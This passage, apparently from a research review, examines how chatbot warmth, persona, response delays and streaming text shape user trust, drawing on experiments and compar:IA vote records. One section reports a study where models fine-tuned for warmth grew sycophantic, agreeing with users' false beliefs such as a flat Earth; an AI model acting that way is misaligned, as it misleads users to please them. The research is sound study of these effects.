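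The rule on matching versions ensures that the public gets the model that voters saw, but a company can still try out several styles first and release the one that wins the most votes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025) defended the site's policy of letting any developer submit as many private variants as the site had capacity to test.

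## Humanlike persona and warmth

A company that tests several styles before releasing a chatbot is also choosing how human the chatbot will seem. A chatbot's *persona* is the humanlike character its wording conveys, including its warmth and its use of "I". Findings on persona are less consistent than findings on confident tone, partly because a persona has several parts and most experiments change more than one at once.

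### The parts of a persona

DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot's text seem human in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*. They collected 395 replies from language programs, mostly chatbots, that someone had described as humanlike or harmful, and found 19 types of humanlike expression. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote "Please don't hate me", and Meta AI mentioned an air conditioner "that I never ended up using". The researchers did not measure how these expressions affect readers.

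The parts that matter most for factual answers can be added one at a time to the sentence about the bridge.

| Part of the persona | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| None | The bridge opened in 1932. |
| First-person pronoun | I have 1932 as the year the bridge opened. |
| Claim of feeling | I love this bridge! It opened in 1932. |
| Empathy | It's annoying when guidebooks disagree. The bridge opened in 1932. |
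| Friendliness | Great question! The bridge opened in 1932. |
| Personal tailoring | As a history teacher, you may like to know that the bridge opened in 1932. |
| Turn-by-turn conversation | The bridge opened in 1932. Shall we look at who designed it? |

All seven replies give the same date, so these features are surface cues. Claiming a feeling adds a claim about the chatbot but none about the bridge. Tailoring is harder to classify as a surface cue, because a longer tailored answer usually contains examples or analogies that a plain one lacks. The features can also have opposing effects. The word "I" may make one sentence sound personable, but "I'm not sure" made people trust a search engine less.

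Some experiments also vary features outside the text. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) uses eight chatbots, one for each combination of image (a human photograph or a computer), name ("David" or "bot#156") and communication style (humanlike or machinelike). This design can separate the effect of communication style from the effect of a photograph. An experiment that compares one friendly chatbot with one plain chatbot can only measure the combined effect of all their differences.

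A chatbot's persona is different from other people's descriptions of AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 815 people, most of whom read articles about AI in either humanlike or neutral language. The humanlike version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording had little or no immediate effect on readers' views about AI's risks and benefits, although a separate set of articles warning of catastrophe did change those views. If persona affects trust, then, it probably does so through people's experience of using the chatbot.

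### Why a humanlike manner might raise trust

Gulati and Oliver argue that people respond socially to humanlike language and expressions of empathy, and that this response bypasses critical evaluation. By contrast, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* treats names and photographs as cues that people process quickly, but friendly talk as one they process more slowly and systematically.

Another explanation comes from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that people judge one another mainly on warmth (whether someone intends to help or harm) and competence (whether they can act on that intention). Warmth is useful evidence of whether a salesman with a possible reason to lie is being honest, but much weaker evidence of whether a source is right about when a bridge was built, because a source can mean well and still be wrong.

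A more specific proposal is that users may not apply the *negative machine heuristic* to a chatbot that converses like a person. This heuristic is the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. Without it, users have one less reason to doubt the chatbot. A humanlike persona could also weaken the *positive machine heuristic*, the assumption that machines are more objective and accurate than people, which might lower trust in factual answers.

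*Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of research on humanlike design, concludes that first-person pronouns and emotive language make a model's output seem more credible and less risky. It adds that they raise expectations, so a single failure can make users angrier and less satisfied. Confident witnesses similarly lose credibility after an error, and both effects occur only if people notice the error.

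### False health advice in a conversational style

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested the idea about machine heuristics in a preregistered experiment with 477 people. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in 2026 and is the Penn State study that McVerry describes. The researchers told participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a sample request, received false information in reply, and then rated the assistant's credibility. The replies varied in how conversational they were.

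Liao and Sundar found that people considered false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, even for claims the researchers considered ridiculous, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who saw the conversational version also relied less on the negative machine heuristic, and the researchers conclude that this was how the style raised trust.

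The effect on trust is better established than the mechanism behind it. The researchers assigned the style at random but only measured the heuristic, so people who trusted the assistant for some other reason may also have been less inclined to call it mechanical. In an earlier conference summary of the same experiment, Liao and Sundar gave a different explanation, the *social presence heuristic*, in which people respond to a feeling that someone is there, and both heuristics could contribute.

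The experiment measured trust but not reliance. It also can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the assistant never gave correct information.

The researchers also varied whether people could check the information. Some participants had no way to check it, some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, and some could choose whether to click one. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. People checked much more often than in the experiment with irrelevant citations, probably because checking a single, sometimes outlandish, health claim with one click is easier and more tempting than checking ten ordinary answers. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and the icon alone did not reduce it. Those who chose to click may also have been more sceptical from the start.

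### Friendly answers to factual questions

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) looked at what people did with a warm chatbot's answers in a setting closer to ordinary use. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested the right answer to three questions and a plausible wrong answer to the other three, such as elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins for the mirror question. Participants could consult any website or other chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

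Roughly half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used a warm one. To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers. Each rewritten answer began with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and ended with an offer to explore the topic together.

The results are a statistical model's estimates of how much warmth changed the odds of each outcome. The table converts them into percentages for someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of that outcome. The *p*-value is the probability of an effect at least that large if warmth made no difference, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05.

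| Outcome | Chance with a warm chatbot, if 50% with a neutral one | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a right answer | 66% | 0.057 |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 67% | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with any answer | 62% | 0.077 |
| Choosing the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | 43% | 0.347 |

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth makes people more likely to agree with a chatbot when it is wrong, perhaps because conflicting sources leave them uncertain. But the estimates for right and wrong answers are almost the same, even though their p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05, so the data fit a general increase in agreement at least as well as an increase specific to wrong answers. The 67% estimate for wrong answers is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 52% to 80%.

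The researchers call the influence of warmth indirect because it did not significantly change how often people answered correctly or checked an answer. Agreement with the chatbot could rise without an equal fall in accuracy because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted non-AI websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none.

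Few participants thought that the chatbot's warmth had affected them. When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its manner, and four of those held it against the chatbot. One said the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

### When warmth made an assistant less persuasive

The same three researchers got a different result in a second experiment. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people in the United Kingdom read about a fictional city that planned a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated. Afterward, participants made the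 decision and rated their confidence again.

The researchers built four versions of the assistant: one warm, one tailored, one both and one neither. All four drew on the same prepared arguments. The warm versions praised the participant's questions and added emojis. The tailored versions said they would explain the matter in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and used analogies from that field.

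The plain assistant, with neither warmth nor tailoring, was the most persuasive. Adding either feature alone made the fall in people's confidence in the experts about 7 points smaller. An assistant with both was almost as persuasive as the plain one, and the 3.6-point difference could easily be due to chance. Neither feature significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant.

The researchers suggest that praise and tailoring may have made the assistant look as if it was trying to persuade, and that emojis may have made it seem less competent on a serious subject, but they tested neither explanation. All of the effects were smaller than the study could reliably detect, and when such effects reach significance, their size is often overestimated. The separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the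 answers, which had changed along with the style.

People's decisions barely depended on the assistant's style. Among those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to an assistant, depending on which of the four they used. The study had no comparison group that read the same arguments elsewhere or simply reconsidered, so it can't show how much of this came from talking to an AI. It also can't show overreliance, because neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer.

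### Warmth, competence and two kinds of empathy

A friendly chatbot can also seem more capable or more understanding, so an apparent effect of warmth may come from one of these other impressions. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. The 115 participants, mostly students, had more than 2,000 interactions with a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

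The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for 58 participants, and its *cognitive empathy* and *affective empathy* for the other 57. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone thinks or feels, as in "You seem worried about the exam." Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, as in "I feel anxious just hearing about it." The researchers instructed the chatbot to show a minimal, medium or maximal amount of each trait. Participants rated it on seven-point scales, and the table shows the change in the average rating between the minimal and maximal versions.

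| Trait | Trust | Usefulness | Human-likeness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +0.60 | +0.53 | +1.31 | +0.76 |
| Competence | +2.31 | +3.02 | no clear effect | +0.41 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.87 | +0.37 | +0.24 |
| Affective empathy | no clear effect | no clear effect | +0.49 | +0.27 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did. This is partly reassuring, since a chatbot instructed to be less capable probably gave worse answers, which people should trust less. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but not more trustworthy. Similarly, people found the chatbot more humanlike when they discussed health or relationships, but trusted it about the same.

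Instructing the chatbot to be warmer also made it seem 0.40 points more competent, which could account for some of warmth's effect on trust. Instructing it to show cognitive empathy raised perceived cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points but perceived competence by 0.80. People may therefore have trusted this chatbot mostly because it answered the question better, rather than because it seemed to understand them.

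Trust rose when warmth went from the minimal to the medium level, but hardly rose further at the maximal level. This may explain some of the disagreement among the experiments, because ordinary chatbots are already friendly. In both experiments by Yazan and colleagues, people rated even the neutral chatbot above the middle of the warmth scale. In the one with factual questions, emojis and praise raised perceived warmth by 0.88 points, whereas Kadambi and colleagues' instructions moved it by 2.83. Added warmth may therefore increase trust more when a chatbot starts out cold than when it is already friendly.

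The tasks and outcomes differ as well. Liao and Sundar's participants judged a single health claim, and might have welcomed a personal manner from a health assistant. The flood budget task called for sober judgement, so praise and emojis could have seemed out of place. The experiments also used four different measures: ratings of credibility, agreement with an answer, confidence in a rival source and a yes-or-no decision. A shift of 7 points in confidence may be too small to change many decisions, so an effect can appear on one measure but not another. The experiments support a modest effect of warmth on trust that depends on the setting.

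### Training models to be warm

These experiments either varied the chatbot's manner while trying to keep its claims the same, or instructed a model to behave differently for an hour. Developers often change a model's manner by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) tested whether changing a model's manner this way also changes what it claims.

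The researchers took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. They told GPT-4o to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy, and compared a sample of 50 rewrites with the originals. They then fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, and one model each from Mistral and Qwen. Human raters confirmed that the results sounded warmer.

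The researchers tested each model before and after training it to be warmer, using questions on trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions made more errors on all four tests.

| Test | Average rise in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
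| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

In a combined analysis, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points. The paper's headline range is 10 to 30 points, but the smaller figure is a better guide to the effect on plain factual questions.

The gap grew when the message included a personal remark. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the original models'. The gap was only 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model, so the effect depends on the kind of personal remark.

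The researchers also added a wrong guess to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." All the models made more errors when the user suggested a wrong answer, a tendency called *sycophancy*, but the increase was larger for the warm models. Their error rate was 6.8 points higher than the original models' when the question contained neither a false belief nor an emotional remark, 11 points higher when it contained a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when it contained both. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

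### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the training data. To test whether this explained the warm models' errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. The conversations and the basic training method were the same, so the warm style probably caused the extra errors. But the replies may have differed in more than warmth. For instance, the direct replies may have taught the cold models to state corrections plainly.

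A loss of general ability doesn't explain the errors either. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a developer who ran only the standard tests could easily miss the problem. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

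Models became less accurate even though the replies they were trained on were supposed to keep the facts intact. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing, warmth often goes with softening hard truths and avoiding contradiction. A model that learned warmth and these habits together may strengthen them all when trained only on warmth. Earlier training on human ratings could have created the same link if raters preferred agreeable answers to correct ones. The study did not test either explanation.

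The five models date from 2024, and companies may now use methods that avoid the trade-off. Messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may also be uncommon. The effect does not require fine-tuning, however. When the researchers instructed three of the models to be warm, accuracy fell in a similar way, though less and not as consistently.

### How the two effects combine

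Besides possibly affecting trust, warmth can come with less accurate answers. In the reader experiments, warmth was a surface cue because the researchers changed the wording and kept the answer. Fine-tuning models for a warmer style, however, also changed which answers they gave. When an original model and its warm version gave different answers to the same question, the warm version was more likely to be wrong, so warmth had negative cue validity.

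Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure how people responded to the extra errors, but we can roughly combine their result with the estimates from the factual questions. Suppose a neutral chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its users accept half of all its answers. Warm wording raises acceptance to 66% for right answers and 67% for wrong ones, and warmth training adds 7 errors.

| Chatbot | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
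|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% |
| Same answers in warm wording | 53 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 80% |
| Trained to be warm | 48 of 73 | 18 of 27 | 73% |

Warm wording alone leads users to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Warmth training also makes the answers less accurate. Together, these effects raise the number of errors users adopt from 10 to 18. The estimates of acceptance are uncertain, but even if warmth had no effect on trust, users would accept half of 27 wrong answers instead of half of 20.

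A friendly model need not be inaccurate. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together in training, or using examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. They leave open whether either method would preserve both qualities.

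## Waiting time, streaming text and visible effort

A chatbot's manner includes its timing. It may pause before it answers, and most chatbots then use *streaming*, showing the answer progressively as the model generates it. Operators can change the timing without changing the wording, by holding back a finished answer for several seconds, or by storing it and showing it all at once to the next person who asks the same question. Timing is therefore a surface cue, but it can also carry information, because a model that takes longer may have done more computation.

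There are at least four predictions about how waiting for an answer affects people. A quick answer may suggest competence, since people who know something can usually say it without hesitation. A slow answer may suggest careful thought. People may give credit for work they can see, so watching the text appear would matter more than how long it takes. Or waiting may put people off without improving their opinion of the answer. Two comparisons help to separate these accounts.

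| Account | The same answer appears at once instead of streaming | A streamed answer takes longer than usual |
|---|---|---|
| Speed signals competence | Seems at least as good | Seems worse |
| Delay signals thought | Seems worse | Seems better |
| Visible work earns credit | Seems worse | Seems about the same |
| Waiting is a cost | Seems at least as good | Seems no better, and people ask fewer further questions |

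### Visible work and slow algorithms

The idea that people give credit for visible work comes from research on websites. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had 266 people search for the same trip on a simulated travel site, which gave everyone the same flights. Some got their results instantly, and the rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds. Half of the waiting conditions showed only a progress bar. The others also showed a changing list of the sites the program was supposedly searching and the fares it had found.

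People who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew longer, with or without the list, so the display raised them, not the wait. Buell and Norton called this the *labor illusion* because the appearance of effort alone made the service seem more valuable.

In a second experiment, 118 people used two rival sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. When the slow site listed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60. Listing the work clearly made more people prefer the slow site. The evidence is weaker for the more famous conclusion, that people can prefer waiting to instant results. If the groups were of similar size, only about 59 people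 saw the list, and with so few people these majorities are barely distinguishable from an even split.

Over five experiments, *The Labor Illusion* attributes the effect to a feeling of reciprocity: people value a service more when it seems to involve effort on their behalf. Making work visible can also improve it. In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay (2017) let customers and kitchen staff see each other, and customers' ratings of quality rose by 22.2%. But service also became faster, so the customers were partly responding to a real improvement, whereas a language model's writing doesn't improve because someone is watching the text appear.

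Research on prediction algorithms suggests the opposite. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) ran seven studies with 1,928 people for *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. In the first two, participants imagined forecasting students' success or a company's sales with help from either a colleague or an algorithm. They read, in these or similar words, that some predictions had come "immediately" and others "after a long pause", and rated how accurate each was likely to be.

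Participants rated slow predictions as less accurate than fast ones when they came from an algorithm, but as more accurate when they came from a colleague. The effects were small. On a standardised scale where 0.2 conventionally counts as small, slowness lowered the algorithm's ratings by 0.11 in one study and 0.14 in the other. In a later study with money at stake, people were also more willing to rely on an algorithm's quick sports predictions than on its slow ones.

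Efendić and colleagues found that people took slowness as a sign of effort from both humans and algorithms. Participants thought forecasting was hard for a person, so effort suggested quality, but easy for an algorithm, so effort did not. If so, the effect of a chatbot's delay should depend on how hard people think the task is for a chatbot. Someone might expect it to do arithmetic instantly but want it to take longer over a career decision. Participants in the first two studies also only read about delays, without waiting or seeing any work in progress.

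### Delays before the first word

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 240 adults to a version of GPT-4o that began answering after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The text then streamed at the same speed for everyone. Each person used the chatbot for either three writing tasks, such as inventing a slogan, or three advice tasks, such as weighing a promotion against a new job. They then rated its answers overall on seven-point scales.

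Participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2-second delays, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They rated usefulness at 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9, while ratings after 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either. They sent about as many requests whatever the delay, but they had to finish the tasks to complete a paid study. Ordinary users may not have that reason to keep using a slow chatbot.

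These results favour the idea that delay signals thought, up to a point, but they are fragile. The researchers tested seven ratings. After a standard correction for that many tests, the usefulness result (*p* = 0.028) would no longer be significant, and the thoughtfulness result (*p* = 0.007) would only just be significant.

Delay had no significant effect on trust. The six groups' average trust ratings ranged from 5.80 to 6.19, a spread about as large as the difference in thoughtfulness, so the study can't rule out an effect of that size. It does suggest that an answer can seem more thoughtful without seeming noticeably more trustworthy.

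Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 45% said it made little or no difference to them, and 31% took it as a sign that the chatbot was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, especially after the longest waits. The inference about thinking was wrong in an important respect, because the server started generating each answer immediately and held the text until the assigned delay was over.

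### The speed of the text

In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) asked 297 people to imagine writing stories or business documents with an AI tool. The tool added prewritten passages, which the researchers randomly paired with five ways of displaying text. Three showed the letters in order at 160, 600 or 6,000 words per minute. The other two showed them in reverse or random order at 600 words per minute.

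The table gives average ratings on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Display | Comfort | Quality | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (160 words per minute) | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Medium (600) | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Fast (6,000) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Backwards | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Random order | −0.31 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Participants rated the medium speed, which is slightly faster than most people read, highest for both comfort and quality. The researchers had predicted that the display would not affect judged quality, since the passages were the same. Participants trusted the tool less when letters appeared backwards or in random order, but trust did not differ significantly among the three ordinary speeds.

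The effect on quality ratings was small. By the bell-curve estimate used for the coloured statements, a randomly chosen rating at the medium speed would be higher than one at the fast speed about 55% of the time. Many participants said they read along as the words appeared and liked a speed that let them keep up, which fits an explanation based on easier reading. But one participant thought the slow display gave the illusion that the computer was "using more power", which fits an explanation based on effort.

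### Pauses in speech and signs of thinking

People are less patient in conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wore virtual-reality headsets and talked to nine characters, including a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer. A language model wrote the characters' lines, and the characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds.

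When nothing filled the pause, participants found characters with the longest delay less engaging and less competent than those with the shortest, and were less willing to talk to them again. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose as their favourite a character that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 33 chose as their least favourite one that took 6.5 seconds.

A pause of several seconds can signal a breakdown in spoken conversation, whereas people who ask for a written document may expect to wait. That could explain why a 6.5-second delay hurt a virtual receptionist while a 9-second delay seemed to help a writing assistant. The measure of competence may also exaggerate the harm, because participants rated how far they agreed that a character was "reliable, competent, and interactive", and a slow character is less interactive regardless of what it knows.

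The same experiment tested signs of thinking. During some pauses, the character touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see...". During others, a loading icon turned above its head and a processing sound played. The humanlike signs made the longer delays feel shorter, but they did not significantly improve ratings of competence or any other impression of the character. The icon and sound had no significant effect. Even so, 35 of the 54 participants ranked the humanlike signs first for future use, so people may like these signs even if the signs have little effect on their impression of the character.

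There is less evidence on the "thinking" labels that text chatbots display. Tan and colleagues left them out to isolate the effect of time. They cite work by Zhang and others (a different team from the one that studied formatting in arena votes) in which the message "Analyzing your request..." increased perceived transparency and trust. They also warn that a staged pause can lead people to credit a system with reasoning it hasn't done. A label shown while software holds back finished text would make that more likely. Labels differ from reasoning traces, which give readers content to examine.

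### A random draw in a French arena

All these participants knew they were in a study, and most judged material supplied by the researchers. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied delivery in ordinary use by analysing public records from compar:IA, a site run by the French Ministry of Culture and similar to Chatbot Arena, where visitors can vote for one of two answers or declare a tie. The site's designers had expected that "Faster responses may be perceived as more fluent or reliable".

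In March 2026, compar:IA began storing models' first answers to save money. When a visitor made a request that the same model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to ask the model for a fresh answer or replay a stored one. Fresh answers streamed onto the screen as the model wrote them, which took a median of 4.3 seconds. To make replays look similar, the developers sent the stored text in pieces with short pauses between them. But the way the server read the two answers cut the pauses short, so the median replay took 0.3 seconds and the site accidentally created an experiment on answers that appear at once.

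The records contain 11,699 answers that the site could have replayed, and it replayed 65% of them. Because the chance of a replay was higher after early April, Chen and colleagues compared answers from the same week. They also compared answers to the same request, and took account of which two models were competing. In simplified form, their calculation is

P(left answer wins) = baseline + β × (R_left − R_right)

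where R is 1 for a replay and 0 for a fresh answer, and the baseline depends on the request, the week and the two models. When both answers are replays, or neither is, the difference is zero and delivery gives neither side an advantage. The calculation uses only the 1,005 *decisive* votes, meaning those in which the visitor chose one answer.

The estimate of β was −25.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. An answer that would win half the time when streamed would therefore win only about 24% of the time when replayed against a fresh answer. In the raw counts, replays similarly won 22% of their 474 decisive votes against fresh answers.

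The figure covers only people who chose a winner, and most visitors didn't vote. Across all answers the site could have replayed, a replay reduced the share of conversations an answer won by 1.5 points and increased the share it lost by 2.3 points, both from about 11%. Replays also made ties less common among voters. If a tie counts as half a win, a replay lowered an answer's average score by 15.9 points, which is still a large effect for a change in delivery.

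It is also much larger than the effect of display speed in the writing-tool experiment, perhaps partly because compar:IA's visitors watched the two answers side by side, while Zhou and colleagues' participants saw and rated one passage at a time. Voting also makes people turn a slight preference into a choice.

### The same words, streamed and replayed

Replays reproduced earlier answers word for word, so the same text can be compared in both forms. For 265 texts, visitors cast decisive votes on both the streamed and the replayed version. On average, a text won 57% of these votes when streamed and 29% when replayed.

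This comparison removes differences in wording but loses some of the benefit of the random draw. The first appearance of a text had to be fresh, because the site could not replay a text until a model had written it, and later visitors could have differed from earlier ones. For 44 of the texts, the random draw could have decided every appearance in the comparison, and the drop was similar, at 28 points. The two comparisons have different weaknesses but give almost the same result, so neither weakness is likely to explain the drop.

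Visitors could attach labels to their votes, and they used them to criticise the replayed text's content, even though its wording had not changed. When the text was a replay, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete relative to the other answer, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

Visitors may not have believed all of these criticisms. The labels were optional, and a visitor who already disliked an answer might have picked whichever labels seemed to justify the vote. The researchers also didn't sort the answers into right and wrong, so the votes can't show whether streaming makes people accept more errors. If streaming raises confidence in every answer equally, its effect would resemble that of polish in the table of ten answers. Because chatbots stream nearly everything, streaming has almost no cue validity.

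The records also help to rule out other explanations:

- A stored answer might be out of date. Without requests that depended on the date or current events, the penalty was still 24.7 points.
- The replay might have lost only because the other answer was visibly being written. Visitors could also give a single answer a thumbs-up, which 5.6% of fresh answers received when the other answer was fresh too. A replay received 3.0 points fewer beside a fresh answer, and 1.4 points fewer beside another replay. The contrast made the penalty larger, but it did not create it.
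- Voters might favour whichever answer finishes last. Among pairs of streamed answers, those that took longer than usual did not win more often.

The second result matters for ordinary chatbots because their users see one answer at a time, so the penalty for instant text may be closer to the smaller figure.

One limit is that the ten most frequent requests account for 62% of the answers that the site could have replayed, and many were short questions such as the capital of France. Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, and the replays in the same-text comparison came a median of 0.9 hours after the fresh version. Some students may therefore have seen the same answer on a classmate's screen and recognised it as a stock reply. Another limit is that the recorded times come from the site's server, so they don't show exactly what appeared in each visitor's browser.

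Arena rankings that correct for length and layout would miss this effect unless the site also recorded how each answer appeared. A model whose answers the site happened to replay more often would have lost votes for reasons unrelated to its writing.

### Slow answers and abandoned conversations

The replay results can't show what happens when a streamed answer takes longer than usual. To study this, Chen and colleagues used 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both answers were fresh. The median visitor waited 26 seconds for the slower answer.

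The researchers compared each answer's response time with the typical time for the same model and the same amount of text. An answer that took 40 seconds instead of the usual 20 counted as twice as slow. Comparing raw times would have been misleading, because long answers take longer to write and difficult questions tend to get long answers.

Even then, something about a question might make its answer slow, so the researchers made a second estimate using only the delay caused by congestion. If a model was slow for other visitors on a given day, its provider was probably busy, which would delay the answer to any question. This approach assumes that a busy provider affects visitors only through the wait. That may not be quite true, since models wrote slightly less reasoning text on congested days, and a blocked server could also have slowed the site itself.

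Slower answers had no detectable advantage in winning votes. Using congestion, the researchers estimated that doubling the wait changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 points, which excludes a large gain but not a moderate loss. When they ignored which model appeared on the left, slower answers lost votes, by about 4.6 points for each doubling, but that result was only narrowly significant.

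Waiting did affect what visitors did next. About 23% asked a second question, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate based on congestion was almost the same but less precise. Most of the drop came from very long waits. The share who continued was almost the same as in the fastest tenth of conversations until the median wait reached 55 seconds, when it was 0.9 points lower. In the slowest tenth, with a median wait of 111 seconds, it was 3.6 points lower.

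Votes can't show this effect when both answers are slow, because they only record which answer the visitor preferred. The same pattern appeared outside the arena in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT's models that took place through a free website between 2023 and 2025. Users sent another message after 39.2% of the 4,378,514 replies. Doubling the wait lowered this rate by roughly 0.9 percentage points, or 1.2 points when estimated from congestion.

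The WildChat congestion estimate came mainly from the older GPT-3.5 models and from replies later in a conversation. For newer models, it was slightly positive and not statistically significant. The drop also occurred at a different point than on compar:IA. WildChat replies were much faster, with a median of 6 seconds, and most of the drop was between the fastest tenth of replies and the next fastest tenth.

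These analyses support the idea that waiting is a drawback, but follow-up questions don't measure trust. People may stop asking them because they are impatient or because they already have what they need. Some of the unasked questions might have challenged the answer or asked for its sources, in which case long waits would also discourage checking. The analysis did not separate such questions from others.

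### Effort or easier reading

The penalty for instant answers contradicts the idea that speed signals competence, at least for this kind of text. Slower streamed answers got no credit, which counts against the idea that any extra time signals thought. Tan and colleagues' result can still be correct, because they delayed the first word and kept the writing speed constant, whereas congestion lengthened the whole process. Readers may interpret a silent pause as thought but not slow typing.

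The remaining explanation is that people give credit for work they can see. In the labor illusion experiments, an animation separate from the result showed the work, while in a chatbot the text itself shows it. Watching the text appear may make people feel that the model is working on their request, and an instant answer may seem to have taken no effort.

But streaming also changes how people read. A 250-word answer takes about a minute to read, and a replay shows all of it in a fraction of a second. Visitors may skim a block of text and miss parts, which would explain why they called the same words incomplete. Text that arrives gradually guides readers from one sentence to the next. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jin and Gong (2026), in which people accepted answers more readily when the text appeared word by word than line by line, because they felt more immersed.

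A replay removes both the appearance of effort and the gradual reading, so the votes can't show which one mattered. Under either explanation, the instant version should lose, and extra time should add nothing once the text is already streaming. Answer length doesn't settle the question either, because a long answer both represents more work and is harder to take in at once. The penalty was 19 points for answers under 300 characters and 48 points for those over 1,500, though the estimate for short answers is very imprecise, with a plausible range from about zero to 39 points.

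*Streaming, Fast and Slow* (Xiao and Yang, 2025) proposes slowing the stream during difficult passages so that the provider can use the spare computing power for other people. Xiao and Yang assume that text arriving faster than people can read wastes resources but doesn't harm the experience. The compar:IA votes suggest that this assumption may be wrong at extreme speeds, though Xiao and Yang were concerned with readers' satisfaction, not with whether readers thought the answer was correct.

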